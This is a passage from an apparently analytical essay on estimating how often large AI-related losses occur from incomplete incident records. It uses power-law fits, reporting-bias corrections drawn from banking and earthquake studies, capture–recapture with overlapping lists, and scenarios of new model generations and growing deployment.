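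A more realistic assumption is that large losses are more likely to become public. Let B's reporting probability be $\sqrt{x/100}$ up to $x=100$ and 1 above that. The record then contains 10% of losses at the threshold, half of the losses of 25, and every loss above 100. The density of B's severities is $x^{-2}$, so the share of incidents in the record is

$$\int_1^{100}x^{-2}\sqrt{\frac{x}{100}}\,dx+\int_{100}^{\infty}x^{-2}\,dx=0.18+0.01=0.19,$$

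or 0.76 incidents a year. Their average logarithm is 1.70 instead of 1, so the fitted exponent is about 0.587 and the tail looks far too heavy. For a loss of 10,000 ($100 million with the $10,000 threshold), the expected yearly number appears to be

$$0.76\times10{,}000^{-0.587}\approx0.0034,$$

which means a return period of about 290 years. The true figure for B is $1/(4\times10{,}000^{-1})=2{,}500$ years.

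The fitted curve underestimates how often losses exceed severity thresholds below about 55 and overestimates how often they exceed higher ones. It puts losses above 10 at 0.2 a year instead of 0.4, and at 100 it gives B a return period of 20 years instead of 25. An analyst who checked the curve only near 100 would think it was nearly right. Multiplying the count by a constant would correct the total number of incidents but make the overestimate at 10,000 five times worse.

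The same flaw has a different effect if the labels are also missing. Fitting these recorded incidents together with A's gives a return period of about 229 years for a loss of 100, while fitting them separately gives about 19 years. Having the labels therefore matters more here than correcting for reporting.

### How banks corrected for reporting

Banks faced a similar problem in the early 2000s, when they had to estimate losses from fraud, lawsuits and failed systems. *Using Loss Data to Quantify Operational Risk* (de Fontnouvelle, DeJesus-Rueff and colleagues, 2003) used two commercial databases of losses above $1 million, which the vendors had compiled from news reports, court filings and company disclosures. The paper assumed that losses followed a power law and that the chance of a loss being reported rose with its logarithm along an S-shaped curve, and it estimated the power law and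 the reporting curve together.

According to the fit, a $5 million loss had about a 10% chance of being in a database, an $86 million loss 50%, and a $500 million loss 80%. One loss in 100 exceeded $300 million in the raw data, compared with about $20 million after the correction.

This is encouraging because the correction needed no list of the missing losses. But it relies on the assumed shapes of the two curves. A heavier tail with even reporting and a lighter tail with biased reporting can produce similar records. De Fontnouvelle and colleagues found this ambiguity when they compared lines of business. Recorded losses clearly differed between lines such as retail banking and trading, but the data were consistent with a difference in severity alone or in reporting alone.

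The correction may also have lowered the largest predicted losses slightly too much. In one database, the largest recorded loss was about $3 billion, but the fitted model predicted a maximum of $1.8 billion. The method couldn't be used for the invented regime B anyway, because five years would yield only about four recorded incidents, too few to estimate three parameters.

Another approach is to use only the severities for which the record is complete. In regime B, those are losses above 100, and five years contain an average of 0.2 of them. The approach becomes more practical if reporting improves. In *Inference for extreme earthquake magnitudes accounting for a time-varying measurement process*, Varty, Tawn and colleagues (2021) studied earthquakes caused by gas extraction in the Netherlands, where detection had improved over time. They varied the minimum magnitude for inclusion with the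 quality of detection instead of applying one cautious minimum to the entire record. This more than doubled the number of usable earthquakes and made the estimates of large magnitudes much more precise.

Suppose a new law made the record of regime B complete above a severity of 10 for the last two of the five years. Using the lower minimum for those years would raise the expected number of usable incidents from 0.2 to about 0.9. This is still too few for a fit, but the gain would grow with every year under the law.

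### Estimating missing incidents from overlapping lists

An analyst with two incomplete lists can estimate the reporting probability directly. Ecologists developed the method, *capture–recapture*, to count animals by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a later catch. If the lists contain $n_1$ and $n_2$ incidents, with $m$ on both, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate of the total is

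$$\hat N=\frac{n_1n_2}{m}.$$

Suppose that one list has 10 of B's 20 incidents from five years, another has 8, and 4 are on both. Half of the second list's incidents also appear on the first, which suggests that the first contains half of all incidents, or $\hat N=20$. Chapman's version, which reduces the bias in small samples, gives

$$\frac{(n_1+1)(n_2+1)}{m+1}-1=18.8.$$

The usual 95% interval extends to about 27, and the true total is at least 14, the number of different incidents on the lists. If B's exponent were known, a total between 14 and about 27 would put the return period of 100 between about 19 and 34 years. We could therefore estimate the frequency more precisely from two fairly poor lists than we can estimate the tail from 20 incidents.

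The estimate is valid only if appearing on one list does not make an incident more likely to appear on the other. If both lists draw on the same news stories, all eight incidents on the shorter list might also be on the longer one. The formula then gives a total of 10, which implies that the longer list is complete even though half of the incidents are on neither list.

*The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) is a data set of aviation accidents. Its compilers had planned to estimate the number of missing accidents by comparing it with two global lists, but they dropped the plan because the corpus already included both lists, so the overlap would have reflected their own data collection. The two main AI databases, the AIID and the OECD monitor, have a milder form of this problem. Mengesha and colleagues judge that they probably share many sources, so comparing them would underestimate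 the number of missing incidents. A better pair might be insurance claims and companies' internal logs, although a claim can also prompt a company to write a log entry.

Large events tend to reach both lists, so severity makes the lists dependent even when their sources are separate. Price and Ball (2014), in *Big Data, Selection Bias, and the Statistical Patterns of Mortality in Conflict*, call the underlying problem "event size bias". They cite a comparison of two records of violence in Iraq, one from the US military and one compiled mainly from media reports. Of the events with at least 20 deaths, 94.1% were likely matches between the records, compared with 17.4% of single killings. If these percentages were reporting probabilities, the reported ratio of large events to single killings would be more than five times the true ratio.

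The remedy is to compare the lists separately within bands of severity. Suppose two lists from regime B each include an incident of severity $x$ with probability $\sqrt{x/100}$, independently for incidents of the same severity. Each list then contains 19% of all incidents, and 5.6% appear on both. Applying the formula to all severities together gives $0.19^2/0.056$, or about 64% of the true number. Applying it separately to severities of 1–10, 10–100 and above 100 gives 90% and almost restores the tail.

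| | Number of incidents, relative to the truth | Share above 10 | Share above 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One list alone | 19% | 28% | 5.3% |
| Two lists, compared within bands | 90% | 10.1% | 1.1% |
| Truth | 100% | 10% | 1% |

These figures are averages for a very large record. In five years of the invented record, only about one of B's incidents would appear on both lists, so the analyst would have to pool incidents from many companies or countries before dividing them into bands.

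Each entry must also be a single event. In their own analysis of the media-based record, Price and Ball left out entries with more than 50 victims, because many were batches released by morgues or totals for a period. Composite entries in AI databases also need to be left out, but a fixed size limit would remove real extremes too.

### A test on AI agents' logs

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested capture–recapture where the true count was known. The study concerns individual actions by AI agents, such as changing a customer's order, rather than harmful incidents. Theodoro replayed recorded agent sessions while repeatedly restarting the software that carried the log records, so that some records were lost. The estimate combined the surviving logs with the final state of the system, which showed many of the agents' changes.

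The 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. Another 23 runs failed data integrity checks, and counting them all as misses would lower the rate from 97% to 90%. Without the final state, the interval contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs. The two kinds of log came from different components, but the same interruptions affected both, so their overlap gave little information about what neither had recorded.

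Theodoro's simulations show that such an estimate can fail without warning. When records of actions that left no visible trace in the final state were 1.2 times as likely to be lost from the logs as other records, the interval contained the true value only 19% of the time but was barely wider than before. In one of the two simulated environments, matching records by what an action did instead of by an exact identifier cut the interval's success rate from 95% to 40%.

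AI incident lists rarely share identifiers, so analysts have to match entries by date, company and description. In the example with lists of 10 and 8 incidents, one false match would lower the Lincoln–Petersen estimate from 20 to 16. Insurers and regulators could prevent this error by giving each incident a number that every later report must quote.

### A regime with no past incidents

All the corrections so far use incidents that have left some trace. Suppose a new model generation, regime C, arrives next year and adds two incidents a year, each with a probability $x^{-0.8}$ of exceeding $x$. For a loss of 100 this is 0.025, so

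$$\zeta(100)=0.9587\times(1-0.025)^2\approx0.911,\qquad T\approx11\text{ years}.$$

The true return period falls from 24 to 11 years although A and B haven't changed. Reweighting past years could not reveal this drop, because no weighted average of their return periods can be shorter than 24 years. The return period is 500 years for past years with A alone, 25 for those with B alone, and 24 for those with both.

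An analyst could reproduce the 11-year figure by pretending that B had about nine incidents a year instead of four. But this would get the tail wrong, giving a return period of about 1,100 years for a loss of 10,000 when the true one is about 600.

Labelling incidents by model generation would let analysts estimate C's frequency fairly soon after release, but estimating its severity would take much longer. Distinguishing an exponent of 0.8 from B's exponent of 1 at the usual 95% level requires about 80 incidents, or 40 years at two a year. Tests before release could help estimate how often C fails, but not how severe each failure would be. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their framework, which tracks known harms but cannot identify new mechanisms of harm.

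An insurer can still state an assumption about C and vary it. With C's exponent held at 0.8, the return period is 15 years if C has one incident a year and about seven years if it has four. This range shows how much the return period depends on the new regime, but it comes from judgment, and more past data on A and B would not narrow it.

### Growth in deployment

Leave out regime C, and suppose instead that the use of A and B grows so fast that both counts double every year. Severities stay the same. Doubling both counts squares the probability of a year without a loss above 100, so four years have the same risk as $1+2+4+8=15$ years at the starting level:

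$$1-0.9587^{15}\approx47\%.$$

A constant 24-year return period would give only a $1-0.9587^4\approx16\%$ chance of at least one such incident in four years. The return period calculated from the fourth year's probability alone is 3.5 years. If the doubling continued, the expected wait from the start would be about 4.5 years.

MEV makes this error worse by weighting past years equally. If 20 and 4 were the average yearly counts from five years of doubling, next year would have about 124 incidents instead of 24, and the return period for that year would be about five years.

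An analyst can correct the error with exposure counts, such as mileage for robotaxis, by multiplying each regime's risk per use by a forecast of next year's use. But incidents may not grow as fast as use. In the chatbot study by Mengesha and colleagues, the relevant conversations roughly tripled from 2024 to 2025, but the estimated number of harmful ones rose by about two-thirds. If the counts in A and B grew by two-thirds a year, the four-year chance of a loss above 100 would be about 35%.

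Without exposure counts, real growth and better reporting can produce the same record. Suppose the recorded counts double each year for four years, reaching 160 in A and 32 in B. The record could be complete and incidents doubling, or the true counts could have stayed at 200 and 40 while the reporting probability rose from 10% to 80%. The chance of a loss above 100 is about 49% in the fifth year and 74% in the sixth if the doubling is real and continues, but 34% in both years if the true counts stay constant.

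If the probability that an incident is reported stays constant, say at a quarter, the record's yearly counts are too low but its growth rate is correct. The analyst therefore needs exposure data to explain the trend and overlapping incident lists to estimate how many incidents occur each year.

Exposure is hardest to count for deliberate misuse. Mengesha and colleagues point out that attackers do not disclose how much they use AI and that failed attacks go unreported. Using their framework, Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend for either AI-assisted cyberattacks or deepfake scams. For voice-clone fraud, they had to use the size of the population at risk, which changes little from year to year, instead of the number of people criminals targeted.
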